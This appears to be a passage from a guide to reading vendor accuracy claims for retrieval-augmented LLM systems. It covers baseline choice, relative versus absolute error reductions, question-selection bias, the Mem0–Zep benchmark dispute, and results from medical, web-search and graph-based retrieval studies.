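| 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with three added tables | 90.0% | 98.2% | 1.09 | 8.2 points |
| 2026, GPT-5.3 Codex, with three added tables | 84.1% | 100% | 1.19 | 15.9 points |

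The 2023 rerun supported data.world's conclusion that structured definitions help, but with a smaller ratio. In its press release, data.world cited 83% accuracy from the rerun as validation, noting that this covered only the eight questions the semantic layer could handle. The semantic layer's accuracy on all 11 questions was 60.5%.

By 2026, newer models had become much better at writing SQL, so a threefold gain was no longer possible. When the older method answers 64.5% of questions correctly, a perfect system would be only 1.55 times as accurate.

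For customers who mainly fear wrong answers, the semantic layer's advantage in 2026 was larger than its 8.2-point accuracy gain. With the original tables, it could not express three of the 11 questions, and Ganz and Perigaud explain that it returns an error message in such cases. It answered the other eight correctly every time. The SQL method gave a wrong result in 35.5% of attempts, often one that looked plausible.

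Other vendors have since used these results in their own claims. Cube's *Why semantic layers make LLM analytics reliable* cites a 15-point gain from dbt Labs' test, which is close to the gain for GPT-5.3 Codex but nearly twice the gain for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Muller-Molina (2026), in *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt’s Semantic Layer Benchmark*, reports that PyDough answered the 11 questions correctly in all 220 attempts. Since dbt Labs had already reached 100% with GPT-5.3 Codex, these questions can no longer show which product is better.

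### When a relative figure is more useful

For systems that are already very accurate, the relative reduction in errors is often the best guide. With the added tables, the semantic layer cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate from 10% to 1.8%, a relative reduction of 82%. The same improvement looks minor when expressed as a ratio of accuracies, which is only 1.09. An analyst would have less than a fifth as many mistakes to find and correct.

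Absolute gains have to be small when few errors are left, since a system that is right 99% of the time can improve by at most one percentage point. But if a company handles a million questions a month, cutting its error rate from 1% to 0.1% prevents 9,000 wrong answers each month. Small error rates also add up in long tasks. If an agent has to get 100 steps right and errors are independent, cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% raises its chance of finishing without a mistake from about 37% to about 90%.

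A relative gain can also help a customer whose questions are easier or harder than those in the test. Suppose a company's current system answers 5% of its questions wrongly. If the vendor's product removed 60% of those errors, the rate would fall to 2%, and the company would avoid about one error per 33 questions, not one per 8. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the product removes the same share of errors from easy questions as from hard ones, and that the company's current system resembles the older model in the vendor's test.

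## Check what the system was compared with

The vendor compared its product with an older model that had no retrieval. The product uses a newer model, retrieves passages, and adds whatever the vendor developed. All three changes may have contributed to the 60% reduction in wrong answers, but customers could get a newer model and retrieval elsewhere.

Suppose a tester asks the current model the same 250 questions with simple retrieval (an ordinary retriever with no other components) and counts 28 wrong answers.

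| System | Wrong answers | Errors avoided compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Older model without retrieval | 50 (20%) | |
| Current model with simple retrieval | 28 (11.2%) | 22 |
| The vendor's product | 20 (8%) | 8 |

The product itself accounts for only 8 of the 30 errors avoided, or 3.2 percentage points. Against this baseline, it reduces errors by 29%, and customers avoid one wrong answer in about 31 questions instead of one in about 8. The newer model and ordinary retrieval together account for the other 22 avoided errors. To separate their effects, the tester would also have to run the newer model without retrieval.

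The hallucination test by Fan and colleagues includes the runs needed to separate the effect of web search from that of a newer model. Without search, the average hallucination rate was 64.8% for GPT-5 and 53.8% for the newer GPT-5.2, both in thinking mode. With search, GPT-5.2's rate fell to 38.2%, a reduction of 15.6 points, or 29%. Crediting search with the whole difference between GPT-5 without search and GPT-5.2 with it would overstate the reduction as 26.6 points, or 41%, because 11.0 of those points come from the newer model.

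### Five baselines and what they isolate

| Baseline | What a comparison with it measures |
|---|---|
| Closed-book: the same model without retrieval | Everything that retrieval contributes |
| Simple retrieval: the same model with an ordinary retriever | What further machinery contributes, such as summaries, graphs or repeated searches |
| Keyword retriever: the same system, but matching words instead of meanings | What a more advanced retriever contributes |
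| The whole corpus in the prompt | Whether selecting passages helps or loses information |
| The correct passages, supplied by hand | How many errors perfect retrieval could still remove |

The usual keyword retriever is BM25, a formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the question, gives rare words more weight and corrects for document length. It needs no trained model and little compute, so a retriever that uses much more compute ought to beat it. Placing the whole corpus in the prompt works only if the documents fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. The last baseline, which researchers call an oracle, is an upper limit because someone has picked out the right passages for the system. Real products don't have that help, but the gap between a system's score and the oracle's shows how much is left to gain.

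These comparisons isolate the effect of one part of a system only if the rest stays the same. Both sides should use the same model, equally careful prompts and the same number of tokens of retrieved text, and the tester should run both at about the same time.

### Retrieval against no retrieval

Fan and colleagues switched web search on and off for two models and left the questions and grading unchanged. The averages fell sharply, as described earlier, but the effect varied by field.

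| Hallucination rate, without and with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2, thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% → 29.2% | 74.0% → 48.8% |
| Research questions | 84.0% → 29.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% |
| Legal cases | 44.8% → 33.0% | 33.5% → 35.6% |
| Programming | 25.7% → 29.0% | 32.2% → 15.8% |

Search helped in six of the eight cases, and the rate rose slightly in the other two. The 2.1-point increase on legal questions is weak evidence that search did harm, because GPT-5.2's rate on those questions varied much more across reasoning settings. Without search, it ranged from 46.4% with no reasoning to 25.7% at the highest setting, and the low setting did better than the medium one.

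This test puts the closed-book baseline at a disadvantage because Fan and colleagues told every model to cite sources for its factual claims, and a model without search has to cite them from memory. That probably explains some of the large gains in medicine and research, so users who want answers without references might see less improvement.

In medicine, two studies with closed-book baselines seem to contradict each other. *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested six models on 7,663 multiple-choice questions. Its system, MedRAG, retrieved 32 passages from research abstracts, textbooks, clinical articles and Wikipedia. The abstract reports that MedRAG improved accuracy "by up to 18%". *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on ten sets of medical questions, with four retrievers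 and four corpora. The gains were typically within 1 to 2 points.

The 18% is the relative gain for GPT-3.5, the model that benefited most. Its accuracy rose 10.9 points, from 60.7% to 71.6%. GPT-4 gained 6.5 points, and the smallest gain was 0.5 points. Both sides of the comparison used the same method of prompting the model to reason step by step, so the baseline was fair.

Most of the improvement came from two of the five question sets. These asked yes-or-no questions about biomedical research, and the corpus contained the relevant abstracts. The other three sets came from medical exams. The average gain, calculated from the published scores, differed greatly between the two groups.

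| Accuracy, without and with MedRAG | Exam questions | Research questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 64.4% → 66.7% | 55.1% → 78.8% |
| GPT-4 | 81.1% → 78.9% | 62.0% → 81.6% |

On exam questions alone, GPT-3.5's relative gain would have been under 4%, and GPT-4 did worse with retrieval on all three sets.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues found a similar pattern. They scored open-ended answers out of 100 by word overlap with a reference answer. The largest average gain was 1.2 points, but on one set of research questions, abstracts from the PubMed database raised the score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 21.9 to 29.0. On exam questions, the range of changes was wider than "1 to 2 points" suggests and lay mostly below zero. The best result was a 0.5-point gain, while Mistral-7B, a small model, lost between 3.4 and 7.1 points depending on the corpus.

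Retrieval also has less room to improve newer models' scores on these exams. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model correctly answered 80.8% of the questions in one exam set without retrieval, compared with 69.9% for GPT-4 in the earlier study, though the two studies used different samples from the set.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the main problem is how models use evidence. They tested models on 100 research questions for which a language model judged that every retriever had found enough information. With a keyword retriever, the larger Llama model's accuracy rose from its closed-book score of 41% to 66%, while that of Qwen2.5-72B, a model of similar size, fell from 38% to 35%. When the researchers mixed in 20 unrelated documents, Llama's accuracy fell to 26%, well below its closed-book score. The test is small, but it shows that the same passages can help one model but not another.

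Their study is limited evidence against retrieval in general, because it included no leading commercial models and its systems always used a fixed number of documents, without a reranker or follow-up searches. *MRAG* (2026), a benchmark in English and Chinese, found that retrieval improved reliability on all its medical tasks and that larger models benefited more. A hospital that wants answers from recent papers or its own guidelines has good reason to expect retrieval to help, but a system for exam-style questions may gain nothing from it.

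### Added machinery against simple retrieval

Many products add to simple retrieval by summarizing documents in advance, building graphs or letting a model decide what to read next. Comparison with a closed-book baseline cannot show whether these additions are worth adding, because simple retrieval might have produced the same gain.

Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025), in *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*, tested two such methods. RAPTOR groups related passages, has a model summarize each group, and repeats this to build a tree of summaries to search. ReadAgent divides a document into pages, writes a gist of each, and lets the model choose which pages to reread. Both date from when models could not read much text at once.

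The researchers deliberately kept the main competing system, DOS RAG (for "Document's Original Structure"), simple. It retrieves chunks of up to 100 tokens, best matches first, until it reaches a token limit. An ordinary system would then present the chunks in order of similarity, but DOS RAG puts them back in their original order in the document so that a story or argument still makes sense.

One test had 229 multiple-choice questions about 58 very long documents, averaging 184,000 tokens each. GPT-4o wrote all the answers.

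| Accuracy by limit on retrieved text | 1,500 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple retrieval, ordered by similarity | 76.2% | 86.0% | 87.8% |
| DOS RAG | 75.6% | 90.0% | 93.1% |
| RAPTOR | 73.8% | 82.4% | 85.0% |

ReadAgent scored 90.3%, but it used about 86,000 tokens per question. DOS RAG did about as well with 10,000 tokens and better with 30,000. DOS RAG also beat both complex methods on a large set of questions about books and film scripts.

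The table also shows why the token limit has to be the same for both systems. If a developer gave RAPTOR 10,000 tokens and simple retrieval only 1,500, RAPTOR would appear to be 6.2 points better. When both get 1,500 tokens or both get 10,000, RAPTOR is 2.4 to 3.6 points worse.

The performance of simple retrieval depends on how it is set up. With 30,000 tokens, DOS RAG, which puts retrieved passages back in their original document order, scored 5.3 points higher than the version that ordered them by similarity, with almost no extra processing. A new method that beats the similarity-ordered version by five points might therefore have no advantage over DOS RAG. Buyers should ask what kind of baseline the vendor used and how the vendor set it up.

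In a second test, the documents were short enough for GPT-4o to read in full. Giving it the full documents produced the best result, 91.2%, compared with 90.4% for DOS RAG, 87.4% for ReadAgent and 84.9% for RAPTOR. Retrieval could still save money, since DOS RAG reached 88.9% with a limit of 4,000 tokens, while the documents averaged 5,800.

Complex systems may still be useful despite these results. Laitenberger and colleagues asked multiple-choice and short-answer questions about one long document at a time. They did not test questions that require evidence from many documents, which graph-based systems and search agents are meant to handle. They also built RAPTOR's summaries with GPT-4o-mini to save money, and a stronger model might have written better ones. Still, a developer who claims that extra stages improve answers should be able to show a gain over this baseline on the kind of question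 that needs those stages.

### Changing only the retriever

Web search agents are harder to compare because each score combines the effects of the model, a search engine whose workings are secret, and what is online that day. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) removed the variation due to the search engine and the live web. It started with BrowseComp, OpenAI's set of questions that require long searches. In one, the agent must find a research publication on cultural traditions, science and cooking from only its date and a few facts about its three co-authors.

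For each question, OpenAI's o3 model proposed web pages that supported the known answer. Student annotators then checked that the pages supported every clue, and searched for more when they didn't. This took more than 400 hours and left 830 questions. The team also added pages that looked relevant but were not part of the evidence, bringing the fixed corpus to 100,195 documents. Researchers can keep the agent and corpus the same and change only the retriever.

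| Accuracy | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 14.2 points |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 14.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 20.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 20.8 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 6.9 points |

The second retriever, which uses embeddings, improved every agent. With it, GPT-5 gave about a third fewer wrong answers and needed slightly fewer searches, 21.7 per question instead of 23.2. Since only the retriever changed, this is strong evidence that retrieval quality still matters for capable models.

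In a later version of the paper, Chen and colleagues report that GPT-5 answered 59.9% of the questions correctly when it used Google's search results instead of the fixed corpus. With no retriever, it answered 26.2% correctly, so it may have seen some of the questions in training.

Reading down a column shows the effect of the agent. With the better retriever, GPT-5 was about twice as accurate as GPT-4.1. Comparing GPT-4.1 using BM25 to GPT-5 using the embedding retriever would give an almost fivefold gain, but that figure wouldn't show how much the retriever had contributed.

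Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 with all the supporting documents provided. It answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 35.4% when it had to search with the better retriever, so most of its failures came from not having the evidence. However, the retriever is not responsible for the whole gap. The agent saw only the first 512 tokens of each document in the search results, and adding a tool for opening full documents raised its accuracy to 43.6%. The agent also had to think of useful searches, which was unnecessary when the documents were provided.

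The size of the corpus affects these results too. In the first version of the paper, the researchers added web pages until the corpus held 9.8 million documents. The embedding retriever still beat BM25, which they took as support for using the smaller corpus, but the retriever's lead with Qwen3-32B shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7. They ran this check only on their two weakest agents, so it's unclear whether GPT-5's 14-point gain would shrink as well. *CORE* (2026) uses both BrowseComp-Plus and a version with 553 million documents, so the same check could be run on stronger agents.

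BM25 sometimes beats embedding retrievers. In the 100-question medical test, the larger Llama model scored 66% with BM25 and 54% with MedCPT, an embedding retriever trained on searches of the medical literature. A vendor that sells a specialized retriever should therefore publish the keyword result for its own kind of documents. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) even does without an index and lets the agent search the raw files with terminal commands.

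### Equal effort on both sides

Even when two systems use the same model, one may do more reasoning and searching. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B has low, medium and high reasoning settings. Chen and colleagues found that, with the same retriever and corpus, its accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 13.4% on the low setting to 34.6% on the high one. Its searches per question rose from about 2 to 24. This 21-point gain in accuracy is larger than GPT-5's gain from a better retriever.

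A developer can favor their own system without meaning to. Developers usually spend weeks adjusting their own system and trying many prompts, but set up the baseline in an afternoon with the default prompt. A published comparison should therefore state the reasoning setting, the number of searches and the prompts for both systems. If the new system costs ten times as much per question, the developer should also test the baseline with a similar budget.

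Timing matters most for systems that use the live web, where pages appear and disappear and search companies change their rankings without notice. A baseline score copied from last year's paper may reflect a different model, as well as different pages and rankings. The comparison is better if both systems are run in the same week or on a fixed corpus.

### When rivals run each other's systems

Setting up a competitor's product is difficult even for testers who want to be fair. A 2025 dispute between Mem0 and Zep shows what can go wrong. Both companies sell memory software for AI agents, which stores facts from past conversations and retrieves them to help answer later questions.

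Mem0 compared its product with several others, including Zep's, in *Mem0* (2025). It tested them on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, and scored each by the share of its answers that a language model judged correct. Mem0 reported 66.0% for Zep and about 68% for the best version of its own product, and described its system as state of the art.

Zep replied in *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics* that Mem0 had set up Zep's product incorrectly. According to the post, Mem0 labelled both people in each conversation as the user, so the software may have treated them as one person whose identity kept changing. Mem0 also added dates to the text of messages instead of using Zep's field for them, the post said. Zep ran its product again and reported 75.1%, which it described as about 10% better than Mem0. That is a relative gain, equal to about 7 percentage points.

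Zep also had to correct its own post because an earlier version miscalculated Zep's score, according to a note there. Hebb Mind's *LoCoMo*, a page by another competitor, reports that Mem0 published a rebuttal that in turn accused Zep of a configuration error. Zep's corrected post, however, takes every score except Zep's from Mem0's paper.

Later figures have not settled the matter.

| Who reported the scores | Mem0 | Zep | Whole conversation in the prompt |
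|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0, 2025, as cited by Zep | about 68% | 66.0% | about 73% |
| Zep, 2025 | | 75.1% | |
| Memori Labs | 62.5% | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| Mem0, 2026 | 92.5% | 94.7% (Zep's own claim) | |

Memori Labs, which also sells memory software, scored its own product at 82.0%. Mem0 cites another vendor's comparison, which put Zep at 75.1%, as a third-party test. But that figure matches the one Zep published in 2025, so it may have been copied rather than measured again.

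Scores from different rows are not comparable because the companies changed their products over time and may have used different models or prompts to write the answers. *We audited LoCoMo*, by Penfield Labs, criticizes vendors for placing such scores in one table as if they came from the same method. Comparisons within a row are more meaningful, although each row comes from a company with a product to sell.

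The right-hand column is the most useful. In both comparisons that include it, a model that read the whole conversation scored higher than every memory product in the table. LoCoMo's conversations average roughly 16,000 to 26,000 tokens, which current models can easily read at once, so the test can't show that a memory system is needed for accuracy.

A retrieval system may still be needed to reduce cost. Mem0's *State of AI Agent Memory 2026* argues that a system that uses 26,000 tokens per question is impractical in a live product, however accurate it is. This argument is reasonable, but it supports a claim about price and speed, so a vendor who relies on it should advertise those.

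Memory systems can also be more accurate than giving the model the full history when that history is longer. Penfield Labs cites a result from Mastra, which makes software for building agents, on a test with about 115,000 tokens of conversation per question. GPT-4o scored 60.2% with the full history and 84.2% with Mastra's memory system. The full history nearly filled GPT-4o's 128,000-token context window, so newer models with larger windows may do better without a memory system.

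Disputes like this would be easier to resolve if testers let each company check the configuration of its product before publication, and released the code for every system they ran.

### When a weak baseline is the right one

A weak baseline is sometimes the right comparison for a buyer. If a company's staff now use the older model without retrieval, the vendor's test measures the change they would see, from 50 wrong answers to 20. A comparison with the best alternative on the market would understate that improvement. Similarly, a law firm whose lawyers already use ChatGPT may care more about how a legal research tool compares with ChatGPT than with a carefully built retrieval system.

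The weak baseline is less helpful for choosing what to buy. Suppose the company's staff ask 10,000 questions a month and the test results hold for them. They now get 2,000 wrong answers. The current model with simple retrieval would reduce this to 1,120, and the vendor's product to 800. If the company's only other choice is to change nothing, it should weigh the full price of the product against 1,200 fewer errors a month. If it could set up simple retrieval itself, it should weigh the difference in cost between the two systems against 320 fewer errors. The cost of simple retrieval should include building and maintaining it, and a small company may not have the staff for that.

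This kind of baseline also goes out of date. For example, data.world's threefold gain from 2023 was no longer possible by 2026, because newer models wrote much better database queries without help. A customer who has upgraded since the vendor ran its test already has part of the advertised gain.

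## Check which questions were asked

The vendor asked both systems the same 250 questions, so neither had an easier test. But the 60% reduction applies to a customer only if the customer's own questions resemble those 250. If the vendor took 40 of the questions from a file of complaints about the older model, for example, the customer may see a smaller reduction.

| Questions | Wrong, older model | Wrong, vendor's product | Reduction |
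|---|---|---|---|
| 40 from complaints | 32 | 8 | 75% |
| 210 others | 18 (8.6%) | 12 (5.7%) | 33% |
| All 250 | 50 (20%) | 20 (8%) | 60% |

The complaints make up 16% of the test but account for 24 of the 30 errors avoided. On the other questions, customers avoid one error in every 35 questions, compared with about one in every 8 across the whole test.

### What the main tests ask

Most published gains are measured on a small number of public tests. Two of the oldest, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, draw on Wikipedia. Google released Natural Questions in 2019, using questions that people had typed into its search engine. HotpotQA, from 2018, has questions that require facts from two articles. SimpleQA, CRAG and BrowseComp were discussed earlier in connection with scoring and baselines.

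The other two tests require longer answers. In FACTS Grounding, from Google DeepMind, the model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens and must fulfil a request using only that document. In the RAG track at TREC, a long-running evaluation programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, research teams answer the same questions from the same large collection of web pages.

| Test | Questions | Corpus | Scoring | What a gain shows |
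|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Short facts people searched for | Wikipedia | Match with a reference answer | The system finds and reads one passage better |
| SimpleQA | Short, often obscure facts | None supplied | Correct, incorrect or not attempted | Better recall, or better lookup if search is on |
| HotpotQA | Facts from two articles | Wikipedia | Match with a reference answer | The system combines passages better |
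| CRAG | Simple and multi-step facts, some of them changing, and false premises | Saved web pages and a simulated knowledge graph | +1, 0 or −1 | A better balance between answering and refusing |
| FACTS Grounding | Requests about a long document | The document itself | LLM judges check support | Better use of a supplied text |
| BrowseComp | Facts that take a long search to find | The live web | Correct or incorrect | More persistent and skilful searching |
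| TREC RAG track | Broad questions that need long answers | More than 100 million web passages | Key facts covered, and support from citations | More complete and better supported answers |

A gain on one of these tests may not carry over to another. A system could improve on FACTS Grounding without getting better at retrieval, because the test supplies the document. It could also improve by repeating a document's mistakes.

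Natural Questions and HotpotQA can still show which of two retrievers works better with the same model. They are poor guides to how much retrieval will help with a company's private files, because current models learned much of Wikipedia in training and can answer many of the questions without retrieval. SimpleQA remains useful for testing what a model knows without search. It leaves little room to measure improvement in systems that use search, because Google's AI Overviews already got 91% right and about 3% of the questions are faulty.

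CRAG's facts date from 2024, but its saved pages and mix of question types still make it a good test of whether a system refuses when it should. BrowseComp was very hard when OpenAI released it in 2025, but agents have improved greatly since then. The version with a fixed corpus is better for comparing retrievers. The TREC track is the closest match for anyone who wants long, cited reports, and its organizers write new questions for each round.

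### Tests built from past failures

Developers often build tests from questions that earlier models got wrong. This saves effort, because a model that gets 2% of ordinary questions wrong would make only about five mistakes in a test of 250. It can also produce an apparent gain in accuracy when there has been no real improvement.

Suppose two equally good systems, A and B, each get 20% of questions wrong, and their errors are independent. On 1,000 questions, the expected results are:

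| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 640 | 160 | 800 |
| A wrong | 160 | 40 | 200 |

Suppose systems A and B each get 200 questions wrong, and 40 of those questions are the same. If a tester keeps only the questions A got wrong, A has 200 errors and B has 40, so B appears to cut errors by 80%. If the tester keeps only the questions B got wrong, A appears to have the same advantage.

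The false gain equals 1 minus B's error rate on the questions that A failed. If the two systems' errors are independent, the false gain grows as the systems get better. Two systems that are each wrong 5% of the time would produce a false gain of 95%. Real systems tend to fail on some of the same questions, which makes the false gain smaller. If B also failed half of the questions that A failed, it would be 50%.

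Asking A the same questions again removes only part of the bias. A will get some of them right this time, because its earlier mistakes were partly bad luck, but it will repeat the mistakes that come from gaps in its knowledge. Suppose A fails on 120 of the 200 the second time. B still fails on 40, so it still seems to have cut errors by 67%. A fairer test would use random questions, or questions that a third, unrelated system got wrong.

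SimpleQA and BrowseComp both used OpenAI models to screen out easier questions. SimpleQA's question writers looked at four answers from OpenAI models and could keep a question only if at least one answer was wrong. BrowseComp's writers checked that GPT-4o, o1 and an early version of OpenAI's deep research agent could not solve their questions. This biases comparisons between those older models and newer ones in favour of the newer ones. The selection may also have raised GPT-4o's error rate on SimpleQA relative to that of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

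The hallucination test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on that model, uses ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. It measures how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations should be much higher than in ordinary use. The warning does not cover comparisons between models, which this selection can also distort if some of the flagged errors came from the older model being compared.

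Measures that count repeats of flagged errors are especially vulnerable to this selection problem. A new model could make as many mistakes as the old one and still score well because it would seldom make exactly the same ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made only slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 but repeated flagged errors significantly less often. The selection of questions could explain the difference, as could training that corrected known mistakes.

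The evidence for GPT-6 Astra is stronger, because it made substantially fewer errors of any kind than GPT-5.6 Sol on the flagged conversations. Some of that improvement may still come from how the conversations were selected. OpenAI makes this point in its section on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), where it expected the older models to do worse because attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models.

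However, selection does not always produce the largest gain. OpenAI reported smaller reductions for GPT-5.3 Instant on flagged conversations than on questions about higher-stakes topics.

### Gains on ordinary traffic

A random sample of real use avoids the problem. For one of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took a uniform random sample of the past text-only ChatGPT conversations it was allowed to use. It had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, then compared the results with a similar simulation of the older model. OpenAI used this method to look for banned content and misleading behaviour, but the same design would also work for measuring general factual accuracy.

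OpenAI has published factual error rates on ordinary traffic for an earlier generation of models. Its chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows the share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim.

| Older model → newer model | Responses with a major error | Relative gain | Responses per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 → GPT-5 in thinking mode | 22.0% → 4.8% | 78% | about 6 |
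| GPT-4o → GPT-5's main model | 20.6% → 11.6% | 44% | about 11 |

These are large improvements on questions that people actually ask. Since all four models could browse the web, the gains come from better models or better use of search, not from adding search.

GPT-5 made far more errors on obscure questions. An addendum to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reports hallucination rates on SimpleQA of 49% for the August 2025 version and 52% for an October version. A customer whose staff ask about everyday matters should expect error rates closer to those on ordinary traffic, but one whose staff look up obscure names and dates may see many more errors if the system does not search.

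Results for GPT-6 Astra vary just as widely. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI changed the hallucination rates in its announcement on launch day, saying it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the performance available to users. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the results of a separate knowledge test by Artificial Analysis.

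| Source of the rate | Previous model | GPT-6 Astra | Relative gain | Absolute gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first version | 12.2% | 4.2% | 66% | 8.0 points |
| OpenAI, later that day | 9.4% | 2.0% | 79% | 7.4 points |
| Artificial Analysis | 92% | 51% | 45% | 41 points |

OpenAI's correction raised the relative gain but lowered the absolute one. Artificial Analysis reports much higher rates, partly because its questions are hard and partly because it divides wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. All three rows show an improvement, but a reader who saw only the 2% would trust the model much more than one who saw only the 51%.

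### GPT-6.1 Terra's fall from 53.6% to 16.7%

In October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model for everyday work. *OpenAI presenta GPT-6.1 Terra* (Crónica Viva, 2026) reports that its error rate on an internal test was 16.7%, compared with 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. The new model's error rate was therefore 69% lower in relative terms and 36.9 percentage points lower in absolute terms, or about one error avoided for every 2.7 questions.

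The starting error rate of 53.6% suggests that the questions were unusually hard, because few people would keep using a model that was wrong that often. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Terra for faster, better-performing AI agents* (Wheatley, 2026) mentions an internal OpenAI test built from prompts designed to trick models, probably the same one. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, has a section on conversations flagged by users, but it is unclear whether the 53.6% and 16.7% come from those conversations. If they do, or if OpenAI chose the prompts because they had tricked GPT-5.6 Terra, part of the gain comes from how the questions were selected.

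Crónica Viva reports that both models ran with low reasoning effort. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on the flagged conversations, the improvements were largest at very low reasoning settings. If the same is true of GPT-6.1 Terra, customers who let the model reason for longer would see a smaller gain.

A fall of 37 points is large, and people do ask misleading questions. But a customer can't work out from these figures how many errors the new model would avoid in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* suggests using the model to read invoices and enter the details into accounting software. If the older model made errors on 5% of invoices and the newer one eliminated 69% of those errors, the company would avoid about one error for every 29 invoices. The relative gain on invoices could also be much higher or lower than 69%, since copying an amount correctly is a different skill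 from noticing a misleading question.

The comparison is also between two models, so it shows nothing about the value of retrieval.

### Where graph-based retrieval wins and loses

The type of question can decide which of two designs looks better. Han and colleagues compared ordinary RAG with several graph-based designs, all with the same passage length and the same small Llama model writing the answers. Two of the graph-based designs, HippoRAG2 and community-based global search, show how far the results can differ. HippoRAG2 uses a graph of the people, places and things in the documents to choose which original passages to retrieve. Community-based global search groups related items in the graph, has a model summarize each group, and retrieves the summaries.

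The comparison included Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MultiHop-RAG, which has four types of question. The first two rows of the table show word overlap with the reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 100. The other rows show accuracy in percent.

| Questions | Ordinary RAG | HippoRAG2 | Global search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | **64.8** | 61.0 | 54.5 |
| HotpotQA | 60.0 | **63.0** | 45.2 |
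| MultiHop-RAG: inference | **92.2** | 91.5 | 89.3 |
| MultiHop-RAG: comparison | 57.6 | 58.4 | **64.0** |
| MultiHop-RAG: time | 30.7 | 49.9 | **53.3** |
| MultiHop-RAG: unanswerable | **96.0** | 85.7 | 19.3 |
| MultiHop-RAG: all | 67.0 | **70.3** | 64.4 |

Ordinary RAG did best on questions about single facts and was better at recognizing when the documents held no answer. Both graph-based designs beat it by about 20 points on questions about time. Global search scored highest on both time and comparison questions, but it lost details needed for other questions. It also answered about four-fifths of the unanswerable questions instead of replying that it lacked the information.

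These gaps are partly due to testing the basic version of each system. Adding a reranker, or letting the model alternate between searching and reasoning, generally improved all the designs, with larger gains on MultiHop-RAG. Ordinary RAG still did better on questions about single facts, while the graph-based designs usually did better on MultiHop-RAG. Han and colleagues also consistently improved results by sending each question to the design that suited it, or by combining passages from both kinds of design.

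*When to Use Graphs in RAG* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests like these are too simple to test graphs properly. A typical multi-step question asks who founded the company Kjaer Weis and where that person was born, which takes only two lookups. Explaining why the company failed in a particular market would require a system to connect financial reports, competitors, consumer trends and regulations.

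Their own test, GraphRAG-Bench, has four levels of difficulty:

- retrieving a fact, such as the region of France where Mont St. Michel is located
- reasoning across several facts, such as how an agreement between two characters in a novel relates to views of England's rulers
- summarizing scattered information, such as a boatman's role for visitors to the Cornish coast
- writing something new from the material, such as a newspaper article that retells a scene

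The documents are medical guidelines, which have a clear structure, and old novels, which do not. Using both gives a better picture of what graphs might be good for. However, the researchers generated the questions from entities and relationships they had first extracted from the text. This may favour systems that organize text the same way, so a company should check whether its own users ask such questions before relying on the test.

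Brief summaries of these comparisons can be misleading. Xiang and colleagues cite an earlier version of Han and colleagues' study as showing that graph-based RAG was 13.4% less accurate on Natural Questions. In the 2026 version, the gap ranges from 1.8 points for the best graph-based design to 30.5 points for the worst. A buyer therefore needs to know which graph-based design a vendor uses and which questions it was tested on.

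### Passages from a real retriever

A test also determines what the model reads alongside each question. Some experiments place one relevant passage among random ones that a model can easily ignore. A real retriever selects passages because they resemble the question, so the irrelevant passages it returns are more likely to mislead the model, as in the stock exchange example.

In a study of positional bias presented at EMNLP 2025, Florin Cuconasu and colleagues found that for more than 60% of questions, the ten highest-ranked passages included at least one that was highly distracting, meaning that it lacked the answer and was likely to lead the model to a wrong one. Better retrievers do not necessarily solve this, because the features that raise a useful passage in the ranking can also raise a distracting one.

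The study also found that a passage's position had only a marginal effect with real search results. Earlier experiments with artificial sets of passages had found that models pay more attention to some positions than to others, but in real search results a favoured position might hold either a useful passage or a distracting one. Arranging passages to suit this bias worked no better than shuffling them, so a vendor's gain from clever ordering in an artificial test may disappear in use. Putting passages back in document order, which helped in the tests of DOS RAG, is a different technique.

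In *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), Shuyang Cao and colleagues at Bloomberg gave 11 models 1,500 questions with passages retrieved from Wikipedia, varying the number and order of the passages. They measured how often retrieval made an answer worse than having no passages, how often extra passages made it worse, and how much the order changed the result. The models were surprisingly robust on all three measures, but none was perfect, so each lost some of the benefit retrieval could have provided.

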